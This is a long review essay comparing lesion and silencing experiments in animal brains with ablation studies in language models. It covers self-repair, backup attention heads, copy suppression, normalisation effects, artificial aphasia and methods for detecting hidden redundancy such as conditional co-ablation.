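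Temporarily silencing the motor cortex disrupted a trained behaviour that survived the area's destruction. Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* describes how the laboratory noticed this by chance. When the researchers injected muscimol, a drug that briefly shuts neurons off, into the motor cortex of trained rats, the rats could no longer do the task. During one injection, Ölveczky accidentally damaged a rat's cortex and decided to destroy the area completely. Ten days later, without any practice, the rat pressed the lever correctly.

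In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) injected muscimol into the motor cortex of five rats. It severely disrupted the skill in all five, although the drug reached a much smaller volume of brain than the lesions had destroyed. Stimulating the motor cortex with light at the wrong moment also disrupted the skill. The lesioned rats still performed their old movements without any chance to practise, so relearning cannot explain their success. The researchers proposed that other areas held the skill, that the sudden change in the motor cortex disrupted those areas, and that they recovered within days of a permanent lesion.

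This proposal could be tested in zebra finches because the circuit for birdsong is much better known. A small area called Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, which birds need for the timing of their song. Five finches with Nif destroyed on both sides sang almost normally when they resumed singing two days later. Five others received muscimol in Nif and sang within about 20 minutes, but their songs were as variable and shapeless as those of young birds or of adults without HVC. Muscimol injected above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the drug was not simply leaking into HVC.

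Next the researchers destroyed Nif on one side while recording from HVC. In the four birds whose lesions were nearly complete, HVC activity dropped sharply at first and some of the early songs were badly degraded. The song was back to normal by the second day, and HVC's activity pattern had recovered by the third. Much of that pattern returned overnight, when the birds were not singing.

Otchy and colleagues simulated how this could happen, modelling HVC as a chain in which each group of neurons triggers the next. Without excitation from Nif, many neurons did not reach their firing threshold, so activity travelled slowly along the chain and often stopped early. When the simulated neurons' thresholds gradually fell, activity reached the end of the chain again. The real songs also slowed down and broke off early after the lesion, then recovered, although other mechanisms could produce the same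 pattern.

Otchy and colleagues call a brain area permissive if a behaviour currently needs the area's activity but gets no essential information from it, and instructive if the area supplies information or computation that the behaviour cannot get elsewhere. The attention head that always adds 100 to the residual stream would be permissive. But a language model with fixed weights has no equivalent of the finch's recovery, so the harm from zero-ablating that head would last.

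Gene knockouts can also do less harm than knockdowns, but for a different reason. In knockouts, transcriptional adaptation changes the activity of related genes, whereas HVC regained its old activity without the missing input.

If the motor cortex doesn't store the lever-pressing skill, it must be stored elsewhere. In *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022) silenced two sets of neurons that send signals to the striatum, a region deep in the brain. Once rats had learned the skill, silencing the neurons from the motor cortex didn't affect it. Silencing those from the thalamus, another deep structure, disrupted the skill, and the rats reverted to the lever presses typical of their species.

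### Recovery does not prove that an area was idle

A behaviour that returns after a lesion may never have needed the missing area, or the animal may have found another way to produce it. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* (Quintana, Bounds and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment designed to separate these possibilities. The researchers trained mice to detect faint visual patterns and used light to suppress the primary visual cortex (V1) in three stages.

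The researchers first suppressed V1 briefly, on a third of the trials, and the mice performed much worse on those trials. They then suppressed it throughout every session for six days, and the mice had largely recovered by the first full day. When the researchers went back to brief suppression, the deficit returned on the first day.

If V1 had merely been permissive, the areas that perform the task should have adapted to its absence during the second stage, and brief suppression should no longer have mattered. The mice also didn't start each session of the second stage badly and then improve, as they should have if the adaptation had worn off between sessions, when V1 was working normally. Quintana and colleagues conclude that mice normally rely on V1 for this task and can switch to other circuits when it is unavailable for long enough. But the light reduced V1's activity by only about 76%,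 so the mice may partly have learned to use what remained. The researchers also destroyed V1 in seven other mice, which recovered substantially but not fully. Those mice had also lost many neurons in the visual part of the thalamus, so the lasting deficit may not be due to the loss of V1 alone.

The finches and these mice show much the same sudden deficit and later recovery, yet the two studies reach opposite conclusions about the silenced area. Only the further experiments, on HVC in the finches and with renewed brief silencing in the mice, can justify either conclusion.

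### How training changes what a skill depends on

Even for one movement sequence in one species, the effect of a lesion can depend on what else the animal has learned. In *The role of motor cortex in motor sequence execution* (2024), Mizes, Lindsey and colleagues trained rats to press three levers in a fixed order until the sequence was automatic. Six rats learned only this sequence. Seven others learned it too, but in separate sessions they also pressed the levers in changing orders indicated by lights. Before surgery, the two groups performed the automatic sequence equally well, at similar speeds and with similar movements.

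The researchers then destroyed the motor cortex. Five of the six rats that had learned only the fixed sequence returned to their earlier performance within days. The rats that had learned both tasks did no better than chance on the fixed sequence, and further training did not restore their performance.

Mizes and colleagues explain the difference with a model of two connected networks. The "cortical" network receives the cues, and the "subcortical" network receives information about recent movements. If pressing lever A always leads to lever B, the subcortical network can learn that step by itself and gradually take over. If A sometimes leads to B and sometimes to C, recent movements no longer determine what comes next, and the subcortical network still needs the cortex even when the order is fixed. The model predicts that a second task with a variable order would not prevent the takeover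 if it used different movements, such as nose pokes.

The result makes it hard to judge robustness from performance alone, since nothing the researchers measured about the automatic sequence before surgery distinguished the rats that would lose it from the rest. It also limits what we can conclude about the motor cortex from Kawai and colleagues' experiment. Complex reaching movements depend on the motor cortex even after training, according to *Task-specific modulation of corticospinal neuron activity during motor learning in mice*. When Lopes and colleagues sent rats without a motor cortex over an obstacle course, the animals repeatedly crossed it normally but had trouble when the obstacles unexpectedly collapsed.

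### Reorganisation takes time

The finches recovered their old pattern of activity, but after other injuries, different tissue takes over the lost function. Hoogewoud, Hamadjida and colleagues (2013), in *Comparison of Functional Recovery of Manual Dexterity after Unilateral Spinal Cord Lesion*, studied six macaques with lesions in the part of the motor cortex that controls one hand. At first the monkeys could not pick food pellets out of small slots. Over several weeks they regained between 38% and 98% of their earlier scores, three of them with the help of an antibody intended to promote nerve growth. When the researchers later silenced the cortex around the lesion, or the intact premotor cortex on the same side, they found that both areas played a major part in the recovered skill.

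Changes elsewhere in the brain are not necessarily compensation. Moreau-Debord, Serrano and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid and Bihemispheric Reorganization of Neuronal Activity in Premotor Cortex*, silenced the hand area in two macaques and found that premotor neurons in both hemispheres changed their firing within half an hour, while the monkeys' grip was getting worse. Moreau-Debord and colleagues think these early changes are effects of the disturbance that may shape later recovery, but doubt that they help movement so soon.

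A better test of compensation is to remove the suspected substitute. *Optogenetically stimulating intact rat corticospinal tract post-stroke restores motor control* reports such a test in rats that had regained their grasp after a stroke, with training and a similar antibody treatment. Nerve fibres from the undamaged hemisphere had grown towards the affected side. Using light to silence the neurons they came from made the rats' grasp worse again, but the same light had no effect on rats that had not had a stroke. Those neurons seem to have compensated for the damage, but only after weeks of growth and training.

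Whether a function survives also seems to depend on how quickly the damage occurs. A stroke kills tissue within minutes or hours, while low-grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour, grow over years. *Contrasting Acute and Slow-Growing Lesions* (Desmurget, Bonnetblanc and Duffau, 2007) reviews evidence that patients with these tumours often have few deficits, even when the tumour occupies a region where a stroke would usually impair speech or movement. Other areas probably take over gradually while the threatened one is still partly working. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because some neurons inside a glioma can continue to function and strokes often cut deep fibres as well. In animal experiments, however, removing a region in stages, weeks apart, also often does less harm than removing it all at once.

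An ablated language model resembles a brain in the first moments after a stroke. Its later layers can react to the loss within a single computation, but the model does not reorganise over the following weeks unless someone retrains it.

### Language models with artificial aphasia

Aphasia is a loss of language ability after brain damage. In Broca's aphasia, speech is halting and ungrammatical, while in Wernicke's aphasia it is fluent but makes little sense. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged five models of about a billion parameters each, from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, and examined the language that remained.

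Each lesion affected one weight matrix in one layer. An attention mechanism has four such matrices, and a feed-forward block in these models has three. The researchers set a random 25%, 50% or 75% of the matrix's weights, or all of them, to zero. They gave the damaged models 20 prompts from a text-based aphasia test, such as describing a scene or repeating a phrase, and another language model checked the answers for 21 symptoms. One damaged model described a picture by repeatedly saying that a boy was pushing a girl.

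At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of answers after feed-forward damage and 56.8% after attention damage. The type of symptom differed more consistently than the number. Feed-forward damage made answers vaguer, more formulaic and more likely to drift off topic, while attention damage tended to produce false starts and word-form errors. These shifts were at most about two percentage points for any one symptom, but they recurred across all three model families. Damage to early layers mostly affected grammar and meaning. Problems with fluency and word form peaked around 60% of the way through the network, and lesions beyond about 70% had almost no effect.

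Roll and colleagues found similar patterns when they replaced weights with their average instead of zero. Even so, they treat each lesion as a stress test, not a measure of what the component normally does, because damage can put a model into states that never occurred in training. Otchy and colleagues give a similar warning about sudden silencing.

Chengcheng Wang and colleagues (2025) and Yifan Wang and colleagues (2026) had reported that lesioned language models reproduce recognised types of human aphasia. Roll and colleagues accept that some lesions resemble one type more than another, but argue that the resemblance is limited. They scored 6,000 human responses, 5,000 of them from people with aphasia, by the same method as the models' responses. Meaning was unclear in 45.2% of the human responses and 14.4% of the models'. Repetition loops appeared in 10.9% of the human responses and 43.4%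 of the models', though the models always produced the most likely next token, which encourages loops. In a smaller set annotated by human experts, 50 of 306 human texts fitted a classical aphasia syndrome, compared with none of the 255 model texts. Roll and colleagues conclude that the human syndromes probably reflect how the brain is organised rather than the structure of language itself.

A later study, *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), did produce output that experts recognised as aphasic, by searching for it. The researchers trained a classifier to tell aphasic speech from both healthy speech and machine gibberish. They then removed attention heads until the classifier recognised the type of aphasia they wanted, and restored every head they had not needed to remove. This worked in 38 of 42 combinations of model, task and target, compared with 2 of 42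 for Chengcheng Wang and colleagues' method. The result is compatible with Roll and colleagues' findings, because they measured what damage usually does, while a search that keeps only the lesions with aphasic results can show that such lesions exist. The sets of heads behind different types of aphasia also overlapped considerably, so the search did not find a separate module for each.

Training and size affected how visible the damage was. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions showed 81% fewer symptoms than their base versions, though base models often fail to answer a prompt properly even when intact. Roll and colleagues detected no symptoms in a seven-billion-parameter model after damaging any single layer. Symptoms appeared clearly only when they damaged several layers at once. The other layers may have compensated for the damaged one, or each layer may have contributed too little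 for the damage to show in the text.

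## How does a language model compensate for a missing part?

When an experimenter ablates a component, the outputs of later layers change in the same forward pass, and these changes often restore part of the component's contribution. Researchers call this self-repair.

### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

The final residual stream is a sum of component outputs, so if the scale of the final normalisation stays fixed, each token's logit is also a sum, with one term per component. A component's term is its direct effect on that token. Its total effect is the change in the logit when an experimenter ablates the component and lets all later components recompute their outputs. The total effect is often smaller than the direct effect, even though later components may need what the missing one supplied.

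Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the gap between the two:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE.

Self-repair is Δlogit − ΔDE, where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. In Rushing and Nanda's example, a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Ablating it removes that 0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the network made up 0.3 of the missing 0.5. If the logit had fallen by 0.7 instead, self-repair would be −0.2. Rushing and Nanda call that downstream breakage, because later components did worse without the head.

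### From backup heads to the Hydra effect

Wang, Variengien and colleagues came across self-repair in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) while working out how GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The intact model gave the correct name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average lead of 3.56.

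Three heads, the name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The researchers replaced their outputs with averages from similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removed the identity of the right name but kept the grammar. They expected the model to fail at the task, but the lead of "Mary" shrank by only 5%. Other heads had begun to copy the name, and the researchers labelled the eight strongest backup name movers.

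Before the ablation, four of these eight heads behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names, one favoured the wrong name, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. This is closer to what biologists call degeneracy, where different parts can do the same job, than to redundancy, where the spare parts are copies. It also makes the backups easy to miss. Ablating heads one at a time hardly distinguishes the eight from the other heads, according to *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026).

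Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step so that the network learns not to rely on any one of them. But McGrath and colleagues then found self-repair in a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind that was trained without dropout. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. For each prompt, they ablated every attention layer and feed-forward block, one at a time, and measured how the direct effects of later layers changed.

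In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The researchers named this compensation the Hydra effect. For ablations in the middle of the network, the later layers together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

The compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where a straight line relating it to the lost direct effect explained 92% of the variance. From layer 14 onwards the line's slope was below one, so the compensation was generally partial and an ablation still tended to lower the answer's logit. Early layers had almost no direct effect, but removing them did a lot of damage because so much of the later computation depends on them.

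### Heads that take over

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains part of what restrains the backup heads in GPT-2 small. When the name movers copy "Mary", the backup heads attend less to that name. Without the name movers, the backup heads attend to it more and copy it themselves. Similarly, the relative of the mouse protein Rpl22 becomes more active when Rpl22 is missing.

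McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the name movers' output that directly raises Mary's logit, and most backup heads hardly responded. Something else in that output must restrain them when the name has already been copied, but the researchers did not identify it.

### Late layers that stop suppressing an answer

Some components lower the logit of whatever token the model is about to predict. The clearest example is a head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again, because words often recur. The head attends to "love" and lowers its logit, which helps "war" become the top prediction. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression.

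On the Mary-and-John task, the same head and a similar one in layer 11 lower the score of "Mary", although that is the right answer. If the name movers are missing, the prediction of "Mary" is weaker, and the two heads subtract less from it. This smaller subtraction accounted for 39% of the self-repair that McDougall and colleagues measured among later heads.

Feed-forward blocks can do the same. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. The head's direct effect is 1, but removing it also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. By the formula, the network repaired 0.7. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. No other component has taken over the head's role. The head's net effect on the logit was only 0.3, which is what the ablation measured. In the Chinchilla model, nearly all of the compensation at layer 23 was of this kind.

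A few neurons often supply much of the compensation. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one attention head in Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last feed-forward block restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. But the neurons involved vary from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive for more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

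### The final normalisation

Just before the last matrix turns the residual stream into logits, the normalisation step divides the stream by a number proportional to its length. The output of a head that strongly supports the correct token usually points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream. The divisor then shrinks, which enlarges everything that remains.

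Take a head in the last layer, with no later component to respond. The new logit is (S/S′)(logit + ΔDE), and subtracting the old one gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·ΔDE.

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ = 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no component compensated for the missing head.

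The same factor enlarges the logits of all the other tokens. If the correct token's logit is 10 higher than another token's, the gap grows by 0.2, but the ranking stays the same. Normalisation can therefore restore some of the model's confidence in an answer, but it can't move an answer back to the top once another token ranks higher.

Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation restored around 30% of a head's direct effect on the 2% of tokens where that effect was greatest, averaged across many layers and models. They treat the figure as a rough indication. Before averaging, they had to limit each percentage to between 0 and 100 because some were so extreme.

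### How much each mechanism restores

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated the three mechanisms on the Mary-and-John task. They started from the direct contribution of the ablated heads and subtracted everything that offset its loss:

final loss = contribution removed − reduced suppression − backup response − normalisation.

The backup response is the net change in all other heads and feed-forward blocks. After ten name-copying heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, the network restored 0.97 logits. The backup response supplied 0.51 and reduced suppression supplied 0.32, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation. Reduced suppression could not have supplied much more, because the suppressing heads subtracted only 0.41 in the intact model. After the largest ablations, the right name still scored higher on average than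 the wrong one, but it would have scored lower without any repair.

They also compared six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. To make the comparison fair, they removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution from each model rather than the same number of heads. The smallest model restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost. The largest still lost about 0.38. The trend was similar in another model family, OPT.

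One reason is that the smallest model had more suppression to release. Its suppressing heads reduced the correct name's lead by about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the largest. In the four smaller models, the lead peaked in a middle layer and then fell, which suggests that late suppression corrects an earlier overshoot. Gupta and colleagues found that overshoot and suppression broadly rose and fell together during training, but did not manipulate either to test this explanation.

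The backup response was also weaker in the large models, though not absent. In a separate test, the researchers ablated heads worth about 0.8 logits and held the responding heads at their normal outputs to prevent compensation. In the 12-billion-parameter model, holding those heads fixed raised the loss from 0.58 to 0.88. In the smallest model, the ablation alone caused no loss, but freezing both the backup and the suppressing heads raised it to 0.73, nearly all of the 0.80 removed. This test is better evidence than a change in direct effects, because it shows what happens without compensation.

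These findings seem to conflict with the artificial aphasia experiments, in which a seven-billion-parameter model tolerated damage to any single layer better than models of about a billion parameters did. The most likely explanation is that a large model spreads its work over more parts, so removing one takes away less, even if the network restores a smaller share of the loss. The two studies also measured very different things: how strongly a model favoured one name over another, and visible faults in written answers.

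### Does a backup switch on?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that compensating parts are active all along and that an ablation only changes the balance. On this view, the word "backup" is misleading because it suggests a part that stays idle until something fails.

The researchers asked four models with seven to nine billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false twin that differed in a single detail. In each model, one or two neurons carried between 53% and 57% of the preference for the correct verdict. The researchers then varied the signal in these neurons using a number λ. At λ = 1 each neuron has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has the value it would take for the twin statement, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between. At each setting, they measured how much later neurons and other small parts contributed to the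 verdict.

A part that switches on after a failure should contribute nothing new until the signal drops below some level, and then jump. The researchers mostly found straight lines:

contribution = own + γλ.

The term "own" is what the part contributes at λ = 0, and γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. If own = −0.2 and γ = −0.8, the part opposes the verdict in the intact model, contributing −1.0. Its contribution shrinks to −0.2 at the midpoint (λ = 0) and becomes +0.6, in support of the verdict, when the signal is reversed.

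Of the 81 parts tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three settings also predicted the settings in between fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance depending on the model. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed the same rule, all with negative slopes.

This makes it unlikely that self-repair usually depends on detecting damage. Backup and suppression are still distinct, since a head that responds gradually can take over another's work, as the backup name movers do. The evidence is limited because the researchers chose the 81 parts for having weights that favour or suppress words related to truth and falsity, and because accurate predictions between fitted points do not rule out a gentle curve.

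Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked, compared with Rushing and Nanda's 30%. But the two experiments are not equivalent, because Ahmad and colleagues replaced one naturally occurring value with another, which need not shorten the residual stream the way deleting a head does.

### Repair is partial and noisy

The Mary-and-John sentences are unusually uniform. Rushing and Nanda instead used ordinary text, ablating one head at a time in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. On average across many tokens, the network partly compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers, but removing one still lowered the correct token's logit.

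Individual results varied widely around the averages. For the same head in Pythia-410M, the network restored almost nothing on some tokens. On others it restored more than the head had contributed, so the ablated model did better than the intact one. Another head's direct effect had no clear relation to what the model lost without it. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain self-repair.

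Some of the noise may come from the ablations themselves. Suppose a neuron has the value 6 for a true statement and 2 for its false counterpart. Setting it to the neutral value, 4, would remove the signal. Setting it to 0 instead reverses and doubles the signal for the true statement (λ = −2) and doubles it for the false one (λ = 2). Ahmad and colleagues found that mean and resample ablation also change the signal by different amounts on different prompts. As a result, even a network that always responded by the same rule would appear erratic.

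The model seems not to compensate at all when certain heads are removed. Rushing and Nanda mention previous-token heads, which carry information from each token to the next, and induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. They suggest these tasks are so basic that the model has dedicated heads for them. The observation is anecdotal and hard to check with their method. A previous-token head mainly supplies information to later heads, so measuring its direct effect is not a good way to tell whether anything replaced its work.

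### Why would a model be able to repair itself?

Ablations never happen when people use a model, so the ability to compensate for them seems to waste capacity. The Chinchilla result rules out dropout as the only cause. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may have a similar effect by occasionally damaging parts of the network by accident, since a network that tolerates such damage would keep improving. They call this conjecture, and none of the later experiments tests it.

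According to the iterative inference hypothesis, the residual stream holds a draft of the answer, which each layer refines. If several heads can do the same job, the earliest does it and leaves a signal in the stream that the job is done. Without that head, the signal is missing, so a later head does the job. Rushing and Nanda tested part of this by feeding the output of a head in GPT-2 Medium back into its own input. The more strongly they added the output, the less the head contributed, as we would expect if the output marks the job as done. However, other heads contributed more when they received their own output.

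The name movers provide better evidence. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, the backups began to copy names. They also copy names in some ordinary text without any ablation. So the backups appear to be regular name movers that are normally inactive on this task. But the hypothesis doesn't explain why the model doesn't seem to compensate for the loss of some heads, and it fits poorly with tasks that need several heads to work in sequence.

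Intact models provide a more direct sign that layers revise each other's outputs. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the angle between the outputs of neighbouring layers. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added. The reversal grew when the researchers strengthened the previous layer's output. In one OLMo model, it was absent early in training and appeared about a fifth of the way through.

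They interpret this as selective editing, where one layer adds features and the next removes the unsuitable ones. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) disputes this because, in the model it examined, the next layer shrank a random direction about as much as it shrank the previous layer's output. General damping could produce the same pattern without selecting by content. Patrawala and colleagues also found no such reversal in two model families, including GPT-2, which provides some of the best examples of self-repair. Correction between neighbouring layers therefore can't be the general explanation for self-repair.

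Self-repair may be a by-product of mechanisms that serve other purposes. Copy suppression improves ordinary predictions. The suppressing head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small is strong enough that removing its direct effect turns the model from overconfident to underconfident. This head suppresses less after an ablation, which could be a by-product of its ordinary role. The rescaling by the final normalisation is also a by-product. Rushing and Nanda warn that other apparent repairs may be artefacts, because an ablation can create internal states that no text would produce.

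That can't be true of all of them, because Ahmad and colleagues found the same graded responses when they kept the neurons within the range of values that real statements produce. Together, the by-products and the overlapping heads account for most of what researchers have measured, and neither requires training to have prepared the model for damage.

### Recovery from corrupted inputs

Models can also recover when the text is damaged rather than the network. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers without feed-forward blocks to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. The training sequences contained no errors. After training, they corrupted some of the numbers in a sequence and asked for the next one. Their ten-layer model still answered correctly about half the time when 40% of the numbers were wrong.

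To see where recovery took place, researchers ran a corrupted sequence and replaced the activity at selected positions with activity from the clean version. In the first layer, this changed the answer's logit about 20 times as much at a corrupted position as at an uncorrupted one. By the fourth or fifth layer the uncorrupted positions mattered more, and by the last layers almost only the final position did. Five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters showed a similar shift on reading and reasoning questions.

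In the ten-layer model, successful recovery brought the network back to nearly its usual state. When the model answered correctly, the cosine similarity between the final position's activity in the corrupted and clean runs stayed near 0.95, where 1 means the two vectors point the same way. When the model failed, the similarity fell to about 0.40 by the last layer. This difference was less consistent in the larger language models.

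Garg and Beck also ablated four, six or all eight heads in one layer while the sequence was corrupted. This changed accuracy little, but they averaged the results over layers, which could hide a layer that matters more. They describe recovery from corrupted text as related to self-repair but distinct. Part of the difference is that a number sequence is redundant. If one number in 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 is wrong, the others still show the rule, so the model may recover without any spare capacity inside the network.

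Fine-tuning on corrupted sequences made the model more robust. After fine-tuning on sequences with half of the numbers corrupted, it tolerated 90% corruption before its accuracy fell to half, and it still scored 99.7% on clean sequences. But fine-tuning on 90% corruption reduced its accuracy on clean sequences to 60%.

### From token scores to refusals

The self-repair studies measure the score of a single next token, such as a name, a fact or the word "true", and none of them ablates refusal. To refuse, a model has to recognise that a request is harmful and then keep declining over a whole reply. Restoring half of a lost logit could therefore preserve the refusal or make no difference, depending on how strongly the model favoured refusing before the ablation.

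It is also unclear whether safety training creates backups of its own. Ahmad and colleagues found the same compensating parts in the base versions of their four models, before any instruction tuning, so pretraining had already produced the compensation for true-or-false judgements. Pretraining text gives a model many chances to learn that task, but selective refusal comes mostly from the much shorter training that follows.

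## How can hidden backups be found?

A backup contributes little until another component fails, so experimenters who remove components one at a time tend to miss it. Suppose a model can do a task with either of two components, A and B, and fails only when both are missing. An experimenter who removes A, restores it and then removes B would conclude that neither component matters.

### Measuring how two components interact

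The missing measurement is the one with both components removed. With it, the experimenter can calculate the pairwise interaction:

f(both removed) − f(A removed) − f(B removed) + f(intact).

If either component is enough for the task, the interaction is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1. If the task needs both, removing either one causes complete failure, and the interaction is 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = +1. A negative score means that removing both does more damage than the two separate removals added together, as in synthetic lethality between genes.

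Another approach is to divide the credit fairly among components using the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. A component's Shapley value is the average improvement from adding it to a system that starts empty, taken over every possible order of adding the components. With two components, if either is enough for the task, the first one added raises performance from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. If the task needs both, the first adds nothing and the second adds 1. Each component comes first in half of the orders, so its value is 0.5 in both cases. Its value is also 0.5 if each component independently supplies half of the performance.

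| | Intact | A removed | B removed | Both removed | Interaction | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Both needed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0.5 |
| Half each | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

*Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) calculated such values for the attention heads of multilingual transformers. These values improve on single ablations, which would give A and B no credit in the first row. But dividing the credit fairly doesn't show whether one component could replace the other.

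Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, avoid this problem by keeping the different situations separate instead of averaging them. They compare what a component adds on its own with the least and the most it adds across all combinations of other components. Its redundancy is the gain on its own minus the smallest gain, and its synergy is the largest gain minus the gain on its own. If either of two components, A or B, is enough for a task, A adds 1 alone and 0 when B is present, so its redundancy is 1 and its synergy is 0. If the task needs both, A's redundancy is 0 and its synergy is 1. The method requires testing each component in many combinations. Aghilar and colleagues could test every combination for ten units in GPT-2 small, where they separated redundant backup heads from pairs of heads that work together.

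Ablating components in pairs does not always find backups. If any one of three components is enough to produce a behaviour, removing two of them does no harm, and every pairwise interaction measured in the otherwise intact model is zero. Only removing all three reveals the redundancy.

### Backups that circuit searches overlook

In interpretability research, a circuit is a set of components that together produce a behaviour, and researchers have written programs to find circuits automatically. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports a test of three such programs on a one-layer transformer with two heads, either of which was enough to produce the output. None of the programs identified both heads.

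An experimenter can also start with a damaged network and restore parts of it. When A and B are both missing, restoring either one raises performance from 0 to 1, so the test finds both. But if the task needs both, restoring only one has no effect, so the test misses them. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) shows that removal and restoration methods have opposite blind spots, which is a reason to combine them.

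Larger gaps between the effects of single and joint removal appear in networks not designed to have backups. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) describes ten small transformers trained to sort. Removing certain components individually lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points. In one model, accuracy rose slightly after the individual removals but fell from 73% to zero after the joint removal. In another, the joint removal lowered accuracy by only 10 points, so hidden redundancy varied greatly even among models trained on the same task.

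Wang and colleagues, who found the backup name movers in GPT-2 small, proposed a test for whether a list of components is complete. A model might have two identical circuits, each sufficient for the task. A list containing only the first would reproduce the intact model's behaviour perfectly. But if the first circuit is removed from both the list and the model, the list is empty, while the model still performs the task using the second. Wang and colleagues therefore required the listed components and the full model to behave alike after any combination of the listed components was removed from both. The number of possible combinations doubles with each added component, so they could test only a sample.

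### Conditional co-ablation

In July 2026, *Conditional Co-Ablation* introduced a search that takes less compute. It starts with components already known to be important, called the primary set, and looks for others that become important when the primary set is ablated.

1. Run the intact model on some prompts and record its logits.
2. Remove each of the other heads on its own and measure how much the logits change.
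3. Remove the whole primary set together and record the new logits.
4. With the primary set still missing, remove each of the other heads again and measure the change from this new baseline.
5. Subtract the change in step 2 from the change in step 4, and rank the heads by the result.

The size of a change is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by the probability the intact model gave it. The experimenter therefore doesn't need to specify the correct answer.

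In the two-component example, with A as the primary set, removing B lowers performance by 0 in the intact model and by 1 without A, so B scores 1 − 0 = 1. A component scores 0 if it does nothing or if it matters equally in both conditions, because the two effects cancel. If the task needs both A and B, then B scores 0 − 1 = −1. In this example, the score is the pairwise interaction with its sign reversed. The method applies the same idea to larger primary sets by treating the whole set as one component.

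The researchers tested the method on the Mary-and-John task, where three name movers formed the primary set and the eight known backups were among the other 141 heads. They scored each ranking by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking heads by single ablation scored 0.60, and the best of three gradient-based methods applied to the intact model scored 0.67. Ranking heads by their effects after the name movers were removed scored 0.76, and subtracting their effects before the removal raised this to 0.94.

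Even with a score of 0.94, the method makes many errors. On average, it ranks about eight of the 133 heads that are not known backups above any given known backup. Only four of the eight known backups were among its top eight heads, and about six were in its top 20. Some of the apparent errors may be backups that Wang and colleagues did not label. When the researchers removed the name movers and held the method's top eight heads at their normal outputs, the correct name's lead over the wrong one fell by a further 0.90 logits, compared with 0.57 when they held the eight known backups fixed instead.

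The result depends on removing the right components first. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those whose removal did about as much damage as removing the name movers. With these as the primary set, the score fell to about 0.40, so general damage does not expose the backups. Ahmad and colleagues also found that the choice of components matters in Gemma-2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, where disturbing both main truth-judging neurons increased the support from four secondary neurons more than disturbing either one alone. In GPT-2 small, however, removing just one name mover was enough for conditional co-ablation to score 0.94.

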